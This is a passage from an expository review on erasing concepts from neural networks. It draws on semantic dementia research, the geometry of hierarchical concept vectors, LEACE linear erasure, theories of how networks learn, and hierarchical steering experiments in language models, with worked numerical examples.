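Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, describe Rogers and Patterson's explanation. When someone sees a canary, the pattern of activation enters the region for animals before it reaches the smaller region for birds inside it. A person who has to answer early can therefore only guess "animal". With a little more time, "bird" becomes the easier answer, because the patterns for birds are similar and all support the same name, while the patterns for animals in general vary more. If this is right,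 basic-level concepts such as "bird" can be the easiest to use without being the first to become active or the last to disappear.

Close and Pothos show that a much simpler model of categorisation also predicts the reversals, so the reversals do not prove that this kind of network is the right explanation. Their model selects whichever grouping gives the shortest description of how similar the objects are, and it does not simulate neurons or brain regions.

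Some stroke patients understand specific names better than broad ones, the opposite of the pattern in semantic dementia. *Contrasting patterns of comprehension for superordinate, basic-level, and subordinate names* (Crutch and Warrington, 2008) compared three patients with semantic dementia and four who had aphasia, a loss of language ability, after a stroke in the left side of the brain. The patients heard a word and chose the matching picture. Those with semantic dementia did better with broad names such as "bird" than with specific ones such as "goose". The stroke patients did better with the specific names in every version of the task. In a second experiment, the stroke patients also understood subordinate names such as "Dalmatian" and "sparrow" better than basic-level names such as "dog" and "bird".

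"Bird" and "fish" counted as superordinate names in the first experiment and basic-level names in the second. The stroke patients therefore seem to have had trouble with the broader of two names, not with one fixed level of the hierarchy. With only four such patients, it is hard to tell how common the pattern is, but Forde and Humphreys, in *Naming a giraffe but not an animal*, describe another patient who could give basic-level names but not superordinate ones.

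Crutch and Warrington conclude that existing models of conceptual knowledge do not readily explain the stroke patients' results. They discuss two possible problems, one with taxonomic categorisation and the other with executive processing, the mental control that lets people focus on what a task requires. *Divergent effects of healthy ageing on semantic knowledge and control* reports evidence that fits the second possibility, since brain damage can impair knowledge without impairing control of it, or the reverse. To match "bird" to a picture of a goose, a person has to ignore what is special about geese and attend to what they share with owls and robins. A patient who could not do this might fail with "bird" while still knowing a good deal about birds.

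A patient who has difficulty with a broad name may not have lost the concept behind it. Similarly, if an edited image generator no longer draws animals on request, the edit may only have broken the link between the word and an intact representation.

### Random damage and chosen targets

Semantic dementia shows which concepts survive damage that has no particular target. Erasing a chosen concept from a network is targeted, so concepts can disappear in a completely different order.

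In the invented example, random damage was least likely to change the number that separates animals from plants. But an engineer who knew about that number could subtract it from every animal's pattern, which would change the robin from (10, 3, 1) to (0, 3, 1). The network could still tell the robin from a fish or a canary, but nothing in its pattern would mark it as an animal. The distinction that survives random damage longest can therefore be the easiest to remove on purpose. Its number is large and the same for every animal, which makes it easy to find. The example assumes that each distinction has its own number, which may not be true in a real network.

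Doctors can also learn little from the disease about how losing one concept affects others. A patient who forgets zebras is usually forgetting many other animals at the same time, so doctors cannot measure how losing "zebra" alone would affect "horse". When researchers erase a concept from a neural network, they can compare the other concepts before and after a single edit.

Some patients lose one domain of knowledge more than others, which is closer to targeted removal. This uneven loss is more common after herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, than in semantic dementia. Rogers and colleagues suggest that cutting the connections between vision and the semantic system might make people confuse animals, which look alike, while cutting the connections between action and the semantic system might make them confuse man-made objects, which people often handle in similar ways. They left this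 idea for future work, and even if it is correct, damage to a whole domain is far less precise than an edit to a single concept such as "corgi".

The comparison with brain damage is more useful for predicting what happens to concepts that an engineer did not mean to change. If an edit accidentally disturbs their representations, narrow and unusual concepts should be damaged first and turn into more common relatives. When Wu and colleagues erased Sonic, Snoopy turned into an ordinary dog, an error much like a patient calling a zebra a horse. Checking only whether the picture still showed a dog would have missed this error, so tests of preservation need to check for the specific concept as well as its broader category.

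The side effects of an edit are not completely random. The edit may damage the concept of a common animal that resembles the target more than the concept of an unusual animal that does not.

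## Removing one direction from a set of nested concept vectors

In the robin example, each distinction had its own number, so an engineer could change one without changing the others. A real network has no labelled number for each distinction. Whether an engineer can still change one concept alone depends on how the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "dog" lie relative to one another. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus another vector at right angles to it.

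### What a vector for "animal" has to do

Their theory covers the last step of a language model, where the model picks the next word (strictly, a token, which can be part of a word). By then the model has turned the preceding text into one vector, t. It also stores a vector g(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(t · g(y)), so the most likely words are those whose vectors have the largest dot product with t.

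Suppose someone adds a vector v to t. The log-odds of one word against another, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, then change by

v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

whatever the text was. Park and colleagues use this to define a concept vector. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely, but it should not change the odds of "dog" against "cat", or it would be partly a vector for dogs. It should also leave alone anything that can vary independently of animals, such as the language of the text.

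If the odds of "dog" against "cat" stay the same, the two words must have the same dot product with the animal vector. The same is true of every pair of animal words, so they all share one dot product. All other words share a lower value, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin. The gap between the two values also gives the vector a natural length, whereas earlier work had treated concepts as directions only. Park and colleagues expect the dot products in a trained model to scatter narrowly around the two values.

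### Why the extra piece is at right angles

Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector gives a vector that raises the odds of mammals against other animals and does nothing to words outside the category. By definition, the animal vector must leave those same odds alone. Park and colleagues prove that the two vectors must therefore be at right angles:

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

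The same holds for any category and any of its descendants. The pieces added at different levels are also perpendicular to one another, as with the piece that turns "animal" into "mammal" and the piece that turns "mammal" into "dog". Each concept vector is the sum of its broadest ancestor's vector and one new piece for every level below that ancestor. By Pythagoras' theorem, a child (a category directly below another) always has a longer vector than its parent. Siblings all have their parent's entire vector as a component of their own.

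Park and colleagues compute the dot product in this formula after whitening the word vectors, which means subtracting the average and then stretching or squeezing the space until the vectors spread equally in every direction. A matching change to t keeps the model's predictions the same. When they skipped the stretching, the right angles disappeared. Erasure methods such as CASteer use the ordinary dot product in the model's own coordinates, where two pieces that are perpendicular after whitening may overlap.

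### Tests on WordNet

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of kinds. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words all have high and nearly equal scores.

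They fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, so that "dog" might get the vector for "Tuesday", the held-out words also averaged about 0.

They then added the difference between two broad concept vectors to the text vector and measured the change in log-odds. The table gives the average over all pairs of words, with the standard deviation in brackets.

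| Difference added | Broad odds, which should change | Narrow odds, which should not |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 (1.17) | Reptile against mammal: −0.06 (1.22) |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 (1.11) | Food against crystal: 0.38 (1.54) |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 (0.95) | Player against athlete: −0.15 (1.14) |

The narrow odds barely moved on average, but they often moved substantially for individual pairs of words, since a change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds by more than three. An edit along the animal direction could therefore favour "lizard" over "horse" even though it is neutral between reptiles and mammals as a whole. These figures also come from vectors fitted without holding out any words.

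Park and colleagues measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors, which is 0 when the two are at right angles. The values were close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, and the results were similar for verbs and for a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B. When a random category replaced the parent, the cosine was far from 0.

Less reassuringly, the shuffled vectors also formed right angles. Park and colleagues attributed this to the word lists, since every word on the "mammal" list is also on the "animal" list. They then fitted each category to its own random 70% of words, so that one list no longer contained all of another. The shuffled cosines fell to about −0.2, while the real ones stayed near 0.

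### What each cut removes

Five invented vectors with this structure show what it would mean for erasure:

- animal: (3, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- mammal: (3, 2, 0, 0, 0)
- dog: (3, 2, 1, 0, 0)
- cat: (3, 2, 0, 1, 0)
- bird: (3, 0, 0, 0, 2)

The obvious way to erase "dog" is to remove from every vector whatever part of it points along the dog vector. The share of squared length that another concept x loses is

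(x · dog)² / (|x|² |dog|²)

For "cat", the dot product is 9 + 4 = 13 and both squared lengths are 14, so the loss is 169/196, or 86%. Another option is to remove only dog's own axis, the third number. The table compares these two removals with similar ones higher in the hierarchy.

| What is removed | Animal | Mammal | Dog | Cat | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dog vector | 64% | 93% | 100% | 86% | 45% |
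| Dog's own axis | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole mammal vector | 69% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 48% |
| Mammal's own axis | 0% | 31% | 29% | 29% | 0% |
| Animal vector | 100% | 69% | 64% | 64% | 69% |

The top two rows show attempts to erase the same concept, but one badly damages everything else in the tree and the other damages nothing. The concept's level is the same in both, so it cannot explain the difference. The damage must also depend on which part of the concept the engineer removes.

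The length a vector loses is only a rough guide to how much knowledge the network loses. Removing the whole dog vector changes "cat" to roughly (0.2, 0.1, −0.9, 1, 0). If cars sit at zero, "cat" has lost most of what distinguished it from a car, but the difference between "cat" and "bird" has lost only 13% of its squared length. The network would have trouble recognising a cat as an animal but much less trouble telling it from a bird.

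Removing dog's own axis also has a drawback, because the erasure is shallow. It turns "dog" into (3, 2, 0, 0, 0), the vector for "mammal", so a request for a dog becomes a request for some mammal. That may be all an engineer wants, but it does not meet the strict standard in *TRACE*, under which the model should keep no distinguishable representation of the concept. "Dog" is still easy to tell apart from "cat", which keeps the 1 on its own axis.

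In the bottom row, however, the losses of 64% for dogs and 69% for birds count as propagation, which the engineer wanted, because both are descendants of "animal". But the propagation is incomplete. "Dog" is left with (0, 2, 1, 0, 0) and "bird" with (0, 0, 0, 0, 2), and every difference between one animal and another is intact. Removing all the animals would take all five axes, removing the mammals but sparing birds would take three, and removing "dog" alone takes one. In this example, a broad target requires removing more axes because it has more descendants, which is consistent with the distinctness argument from research on human categories.

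In the example, removing dog's axis leaves cat's own piece intact, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for siblings. Park and colleagues prove nothing about the angle between dog's own piece and cat's own piece, and the two could overlap if, say, both contain something about pets. If cat's own piece were (0.6, 0.8) on the last two mammal axes instead of (0, 1), removing dog's axis would take away 36% of what makes a cat different from other mammals, though only 3% of the whole cat vector.

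Park and colleagues give similar advice to researchers who try to split a model's activations into features. They warn that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" point in such similar directions that they may be hard to separate, and suggest working with the differences between child and parent vectors instead.

### The comparison set decides the cut

In practice, engineers usually have to find a concept vector by comparing examples that contain the concept with examples that do not, and the second set largely determines which vector they get. In the invented tree, comparing dogs with cars gives the whole dog vector, while comparing dogs with mammals in general gives dog's own axis. Comparing dogs with cats gives (0, 0, 1, −1, 0). Removing that direction makes the dog and cat vectors identical and reduces the squared length of each by about 4%.

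*LEACE* (2023) extends this kind of comparison to labels with any number of classes. It gives an exact formula for the smallest edit after which no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that ignores the input. A linear classifier scores an input by a weighted sum of its activations.

The formula relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than chance at predicting a label if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score over all dogs equals its score for the average dog activation. So if dogs and cats have the same average activation, the classifier gives both groups the same average score, whatever its weights. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that if the averages differ at all, some linear classifier can do better than chance.

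The eraser therefore only has to remove the directions along which the class averages differ:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average and W whitens the activations, much as Park and colleagues whitened their word vectors. P projects the whitened activation onto the differences between classes, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. Because whitening accounts for how activations vary together, the eraser can remove the label while changing everything else as little as possible.

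The averages of k classes differ in at most k − 1 dimensions, so the eraser removes at most k − 1 dimensions. Erasing a dog/cat/bird label from the invented tree removes two. All three animals end up at the same point, which is (3, 1.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67) without whitening, and the "animal" coordinate stays at 3.

Erasing a finer label can therefore require removing more directions than erasing a coarser one, but never fewer. If a fine label only subdivides the classes of a coarse one, each coarse average is a weighted average of fine averages, so making the fine averages equal also makes the coarse ones equal. For example, erasing breed labels from a collection of dogs, cats and cars would also erase the dog/cat/car label, as long as the breed labels covered every example. Erasing a coarse label does not necessarily erase the finer ones. After a linear eraser removes the label "animal or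 not", dogs, cats and birds can still differ from one another and from cars. A classifier with one more step could then identify each kind separately and label all three as animals.

This link between level and the number of dimensions removed applies only to complete sets of labels. A yes/no label has two classes at any level, so erasing "animal or not", "dog or not" or "corgi or not" removes at most one dimension. The k − 1 rule therefore doesn't help an engineer predict whether removing a single broad concept will do more harm than removing a single narrow one.

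The experiments in *LEACE* suggest that the number of dimensions removed is a poor guide to harm. One experiment erased gender, a two-class label, from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. Classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy on the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Another experiment erased part of speech, which has 18 classes, from one BERT layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while an older method, INLP, removed 360 and still left some of the information behind.

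The clearest comparison comes from erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models. The measure is prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions, same number | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL, an eraser that ignores correlations | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

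Removing part of speech more than doubled the loss, while random cuts of the same size had almost no effect. A model needs part of speech for nearly every word, so this is some evidence that removing broad distinctions harms a model. It is only weak evidence that a concept's level in the hierarchy matters, because the experiment had no narrow label for comparison. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts.

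Nobody appears to have published such a test on a category hierarchy. It would not be hard to fit LEACE to yes/no labels for "animal", "dog" and "corgi" on the same activations, with the same comparison set each time, and measure how each removal affects the other categories. Removing random directions would again serve as a control. Even a clear result would apply only to linear classifiers, and a network's later layers, which are nonlinear, might recover a label that LEACE had hidden.

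### Do random words form the same pattern?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles Park and colleagues found reveal little about how a model stores hierarchies. They repeated the analysis on word lists that should not have this structure and saw much the same geometry. One set contained emotions, where joy and sadness ought to point in opposite directions but came out roughly perpendicular. Another contained categories of randomly chosen objects. They also saw much the same geometry after replacing Gemma's trained word vectors with random ones.

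Their explanation is that almost any two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and that whitening pushes the word vectors further apart. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make every word perpendicular to every other, and the theorem would hold for any hierarchy, even a made-up one. Gemma has about 256,000 words and word pieces, far more than its dimensions, so the effect is only approximate.

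In an example from Park and colleagues' paper, a meaningless parent category consists of "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", and its child consists of the first three. If each word has its own axis and each category is the average of its words' vectors, the parent is (⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙), the child is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the difference between them is perpendicular to the parent.

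It works because the parent's vector gives all six words the same score, ⅙, and therefore any average of them too. The theorem's right angle amounts to little more than the fact that a vector that scores all animals equally also scores the average mammal the same as the average animal. With enough dimensions, one can find a vector that scores any list of words equally, even if the words have nothing in common.

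Comparing with a random parent does not answer the objection. If two vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine between their difference and the vector subtracted is about −0.71 by arithmetic alone. A random parent would therefore look very different from both a real parent and the meaningless one above.

Park and colleagues' tests with partial word lists are a better reply. The animal vector gave high scores to animals left out of the fitting. Vectors fitted to shuffled lists did not give high scores to words left off those lists, as expected when the lists are meaningless. The right angles in the real data also remained when the parent and child vectors were fitted to different samples of words, while those in the shuffled data did not. Some later work is also evidence against whitening as the whole explanation. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word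 Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to which words appear together, and reports that its conclusions about Gemma hold with and without whitening.

The objection seems right about the right angles, but the vectors do seem to carry information about categories. Park and colleagues also found that siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" had similar vectors in the real data and nearly perpendicular ones in the shuffled data. High dimension cannot produce that similarity, because it tends to make vectors nearly perpendicular.

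### When the vectors come from inside the model

All of these tests use output vectors for single words, and Park and colleagues say that their way of choosing the inner product works only at the final layer. Most erasure happens at earlier layers. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, tested the idea on the inner layers of two language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics suits this test because its categories have exact definitions. For example, every abelian group is a group, but not every group is abelian.

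Gangloff built each concept vector from a separate set of short texts about that concept, so the parent's examples did not include the child's. When Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' estimator to these texts, the parent's vector was not at a right angle to the step from parent to child. The change of layer may not be the only reason, because many of these concepts have names several tokens long and Gangloff computed their vectors from texts instead of lists of single words.

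Simpler vectors, made by averaging activations and subtracting the overall mean, did capture how closely concepts were related. In the 7-billion-parameter model, texts about a structure scored 42% as high on the vector for an ancestor three steps away as the ancestor's own texts did, and 26% as high for an ancestor five steps away. But they scored no higher on ancestors than on unrelated structures at the same distance. If that holds for ordinary categories, removing a concept's vector should harm nearby concepts more than distant ones, and should affect the categories above it no differently from other concepts at the same distance.

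The models did encode which concept included which. Gangloff trained a linear classifier to judge statements such as "x is an abelian group" and tested it on near misses, where x is a group but not an abelian one. The classifier ranked true statements above near misses about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger. The concept vectors could not distinguish the two. An engineer could therefore delete the vector for a category and leave the model's information about what belongs to it largely intact.

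Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, had more success at the inner layers with a different method, which learns a map from each child to its parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps worked best when they kept roughly 150 to 250 dimensions. This suggests that the full set of distinctions at one level takes up far more dimensions than the five axes of the invented tree, though a single concept need not take up 150, because each map covers many parents at once.

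### Which parts of the example hold up

The warning about removing a whole concept vector is the best supported. It depends only on siblings and ancestors having similar vectors, and the similarity between siblings is the part of the geometry that random words do not reproduce. Wu and colleagues caused this kind of damage to Snoopy when they erased Sonic.

An engineer can apply Wu and colleagues' repair for Snoopy to any set of concept vectors, whether or not the theorem holds, by subtracting from the dog vector whatever it shares with the concepts to keep. If the theorem were exactly true, subtracting the parent would be enough to protect all the ancestors. The result depends on how much of the dog vector remains after the subtraction, because if almost nothing remains, the engineer has little to remove from the network.

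The percentages are the weakest part of the example because they depend on the length chosen for each step. The example gives "animal" a 3, "mammal" a 2, and "dog" and "cat" a 1 each, so most of every vector is shared. With the order reversed, "dog" would be (1, 2, 3, 0, 0) and "cat" (1, 2, 0, 3, 0), and removing the whole dog vector would remove only 13% of cat's squared length instead of 86%. Both versions satisfy the theorem. Which is more realistic depends on whether real networks represent broad distinctions with longer steps than narrow ones, or the reverse.

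## Broad distinctions as the strongest directions in language models

Removing a concept vector does more damage to the concept's siblings if the broad steps in the hierarchy are longer than the narrow ones. Two mathematical theories predict that the broadest distinctions have the strongest directions in a network. But in both theories, a direction's strength is a total over all the concepts in a tree, so a strong direction can still be a short step for each concept.

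### Networks learn broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how a deep linear network learns. Such a network multiplies its input by two or more matrices, with no nonlinear step in between. Theirs has two matrices, takes an item such as "canary" as input and learns to predict the item's features. Their smallest example has four items and seven features:

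| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature all four share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition breaks a table like this into separate patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to the features that go with it, and its singular value measures how much of the table it explains. Here the values are √7 ≈ 2.65 for what all four items have in common, √3 ≈ 1.73 for animals against plants, and 1 each for canary against salmon and oak against rose. The animal–plant pattern is stronger than the canary–salmon and oak–rose patterns because it helps predict the features of all four items, while they each help with only two.

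Saxe and colleagues showed that a network starting from small random weights learns each pattern almost independently. A pattern's strength stays near zero for a while and then climbs quickly to its singular value, s. The time this takes is about

t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the tiny strength at the start. The logarithm changes little, so doubling s roughly halves the time. The network therefore learns to tell animals from plants first, and needs about 1.7 times as long to tell a canary from a salmon. Patients with semantic dementia lose distinctions in the reverse order. A network with only one matrix learns all the patterns at about the same time, so the order depends on having more than one layer.

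In larger trees, broader distinctions also always have larger singular values if features pass from parent to child with a small chance of changing at each branch. However, Saxe and colleagues describe other hierarchies in which the middle level has the largest singular values. The square of a category's singular value equals an item's total similarity to its own category, minus its total similarity to one sibling category.

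Take eight invented items in two broad categories, each containing two middle categories of two items. Every item has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to its partner in the same middle category and 0 to anything in the other broad category. The squared singular values then depend on how similar items are across the two middle categories that share a parent:

| Distinction | Similarity of 0.3 | Similarity of −0.3 |
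|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Between middle categories | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Between single items | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A negative similarity means that items in sibling categories tend to have opposite features. The broad and middle levels then swap places, and the network learns the middle distinction first, even though the tree has not changed. Hoffmann and Ziessler found a similar result in people using drawings.

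### A strong direction can be a short step

The network's hidden layer consists of the numbers between its two matrices. An item's position along a pattern is proportional to √s in the hidden layer and to s in the output, so strong patterns stand out more in what the network predicts than in how it represents the items. For the canary, the squared lengths are:

| Pattern | Hidden layer | Output |
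|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 0.66 | 1.75 |
| Animals against plants | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the hidden layer, the canary is slightly further along the narrow direction than along the broad one, even though the broad one has the larger singular value. This is because the broad pattern spreads its strength over four items, while the narrow one concentrates it on two. In the output, the broad step is longer. So even in this tiny network, which step is longer depends on where one measures. Activation steering works on hidden activations, where the broad step is shorter in this example.

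If an engineer deletes the animal–plant pattern, the network's predictions for the canary become 0.5 for moving, 0.5 for having roots, 0.75 for flying and −0.25 for swimming. These predictions no longer indicate whether the canary moves or has roots, but they still indicate that it flies. The other three items change in the same way. If the engineer instead deletes the canary–salmon pattern, the predictions for both the canary and the salmon become 0.5 for flying and 0.5 for swimming, while those for the oak and the rose do not change.

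Deleting a strong pattern is no harder than deleting a weak one, because in both cases the engineer sets one number to zero. Strength might matter more for whether the pattern stays deleted. If someone later trained the edited network on the original data, the formula for learning time suggests that the animal–plant pattern would come back sooner than the canary–salmon pattern. This is only an inference, because Saxe and colleagues derived the formula for networks that start with almost no knowledge, and they warn that learning can go very differently in a network that already has some.

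### A seven-word tree

Language models learn from text instead of tables of features, but text has a similar structure because related words tend to appear near each other. Nava and Wyart base a theory on this in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They counted how often pairs of nouns occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight, and scored each pair with

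M = 2(P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (P₁₂ + P₁P₂)

Here P₁₂ is the probability of the pair, and P₁P₂ is what that probability would be if the two words were unrelated. M is 0 for unrelated words and cannot exceed 2.

On average, M falls as words get further apart in WordNet, where distance is the number of steps up or down the tree from one word to the other. The curve that Nava and Wyart fitted is f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d). They illustrate it with this tree:

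- organism
  - plant
    - flower
    - tree
  - animal
    - bird
    - fish

| Distance | Example | f(d) | Pairs occur, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | about 120 times as often |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it, produces vectors whose dot products approximate M. If M follows the curve, the eigenvectors of the 7 × 7 table of f(d) give the main directions along which the seven word vectors vary. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the seven vectors' squared components along its direction. The largest eigenvalue, about 3.47, belongs to a direction that does not separate the branches, because all seven words have the same sign along it.

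A split between two leaves is the easiest to calculate. Only "bird" and "fish" have positions on the bird/fish direction, and these are equal and opposite. Its eigenvalue is

f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

and the flower/tree direction has the same value.

The plant/animal split involves six words and combines two contrasts. One sets "plant" against "animal", and its strength is again f(0) − f(2) = 1.80. The other sets "flower" and "tree" against "bird" and "fish", with a strength of f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) = 2.11. The two contrasts also reinforce each other by √2 · (f(1) − f(3)) = 0.74, because each leaf appears more often with its own parent than with the other one. Together they make a small matrix:

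| | Plant against animal | Leaves against leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Plant against animal | 1.80 | 0.74 |
| Leaves against leaves | 0.74 | 2.11 |

Its eigenvalues are 2.71 and 1.20, so the leading plant/animal direction is about one and a half times as strong as a split between two leaves.

The top-left entry of the matrix is 1.80, the same as for a leaf split. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as every entry on its diagonal, so here it is at least 1.80. Nava and Wyart extend this argument to taller trees and prove that, if every branch divides in the same way, the leading direction for a broad split is at least as strong as the leading direction for any split below it.

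### What a larger eigenvalue means for removal

The same calculation gives the share of each word's squared length that an engineer would remove along with a direction:

| Direction removed | All seven words together | "Plant", "animal" | "Bird", "fish" | "Flower", "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading plant/animal direction | 20% | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Bird/fish direction | 13% | 0% | 46% | 0% |

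Removing the broad direction takes more from the tree in total, but removing the narrow direction takes more than twice as much from "bird" and "fish" as removing the broad one does. The broad direction has the larger eigenvalue because it involves six words instead of two. Adding more plants and animals to the tree could raise that eigenvalue further without lengthening the step for "bird".

Removing the leading plant/animal direction also doesn't fully remove the distinction, because the direction with eigenvalue 1.20 separates plants from animals too. Removing both directions removes 28% of the total, whereas the bird/fish distinction disappears after removing just one. This fits the argument from the invented tree that an engineer may have to remove more dimensions to erase a broad distinction.

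These percentages don't measure how much a model relied on a direction, which can only be found by testing the model after the direction is removed. In the *LEACE* experiments, for example, removing part of speech harmed LLaMA far more than removing the same number of random directions did.

A direction with a large eigenvalue is easier to estimate from examples because noise in the data is less likely to hide it. That should help an engineer find and remove a broad distinction.

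Nava and Wyart tested the theory on 15-word trees from WordNet, taking up to 5,000 trees from each of 21 broad categories. They compared the leading directions that the curve predicts with those of real word vectors. Vectors from word2vec and output vectors from Gemma 2B both matched the predictions much better than vectors randomly reassigned to different words. In artificial vectors made from the curve alone, a parent's concept vector was also nearly perpendicular to the step to its child, so word statistics may be enough to explain that pattern.

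The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, although still stronger than for the shuffled versions. Most erasure methods work on inner layers, so the theory has the least support where it would be most useful to engineers. Nava and Wyart also excluded ambiguous words, and when testing the middle layers they gave the models only names such as "Animal", without a surrounding sentence. Inner layers may represent "bird" quite differently when it appears in the middle of a paragraph.

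### Reading a hierarchy and steering with it

Sakata and colleagues provide more direct evidence about inner layers, because they tested whether directions found there change a model's predictions. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, gives the model prompts such as "Tokyo is part of" and approximates its computation between two layers with a matrix. The matrix turns the activation for "Tokyo" at the earlier layer into the activation for "Japan" at the later one. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used layers 12 and 21 of 32. Applying the matrix in reverse gives a concept vector for each parent, such as "Japan", in the same space as the activations of its children.

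They applied the method to four language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B) and to hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They kept only facts that a model already got right, and tested the method on branches they had not used to fit it. For locations, they fitted the matrices on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

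To decode a child's parent, Sakata and colleagues chose the parent whose concept vector had the largest dot product with the child's activation. To steer the model, they subtracted the vector for the true parent at every layer and added the vector for a different one. Steering succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five domains, were:

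| Source of the concept vectors | Decoding | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's activations | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear classifier (support vector machine) | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Random directions of the same length worked only 0.14% of the time. But the steering test is lenient, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a related test with a full list of possible answers, steering raised how often the new parent ranked first from 1% to 31%.

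Good decoding did not guarantee good steering. For organisms, Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 on decoding but only 0.12 on steering. Research topics were hard to steer in all four models, with scores between 0.12 and 0.19, although decoding was right more than half of the time. The models may not use these directions much when they answer, or the method may have found directions that are good for decoding a parent but poor for changing it. In either case, an engineer who chose a direction only because a classifier could decode the parent from it might remove it and see little change in the model's answers.

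A concept's domain also mattered more than its level. When Sakata and colleagues used one matrix for all levels and domains, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.66 on decoding and 0.36 on steering. Using a separate matrix for each level raised the steering score only to 0.38, while using one for each domain raised it to 0.51. A direction that works for countries and continents may therefore work poorly for species and their classes, even at the same depth.

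### Changing a parent and checking its ancestors

Moving Tokyo from Japan to China should change its country but leave it in Eastern Asia and Asia. Moving it to Turkey should also change the region to Western Asia, and moving it to France should change the continent as well. Sakata and colleagues tested all three kinds of edit. They steered only the direct parent, then asked the model about the parent and each higher ancestor in separate prompts. The table gives the success rates for locations in Llama 3.1 8B.

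| Example of the edit | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan to China | 0.42 (change) | 0.85 (preserve) | 0.85 (preserve) |
| Japan to Turkey | 0.32 (change) | 0.55 (change) | 0.85 (preserve) |
| Japan to France | 0.30 (change) | 0.56 (change) | 0.63 (change) |

The words in brackets show what should happen. An ancestor counts as changed if the new label scores higher than the old one, and as preserved if the shared label still scores highest of all candidates.

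The change rates are better evidence than the preservation rates that the edits follow the hierarchy, because an edit that did nothing would also preserve the ancestors. The vectors made by averaging activations preserved the ancestors slightly more often, in 86% to 87% of cases, but changed the country in only 12% to 29%. In one successful case, Sakata and colleagues steered the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model then also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia.

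Edits across continents changed the continent about twice as often as the country. If the rates cover the same set of places, at least a third of the edits changed a city's continent but not its country. This may be because the vectors for France and Japan differ in everything that separates Europe from Asia, so even an imprecise edit from Japan to France pushes the model towards Europe. That would fit the idea that broad distinctions are easier to shift, but the test did not control for how strongly each edit pushed at each level. Sakata and colleagues also caution that their results do not show that the model rewrites a whole chain of categories or passes a change from one ancestor to the next.

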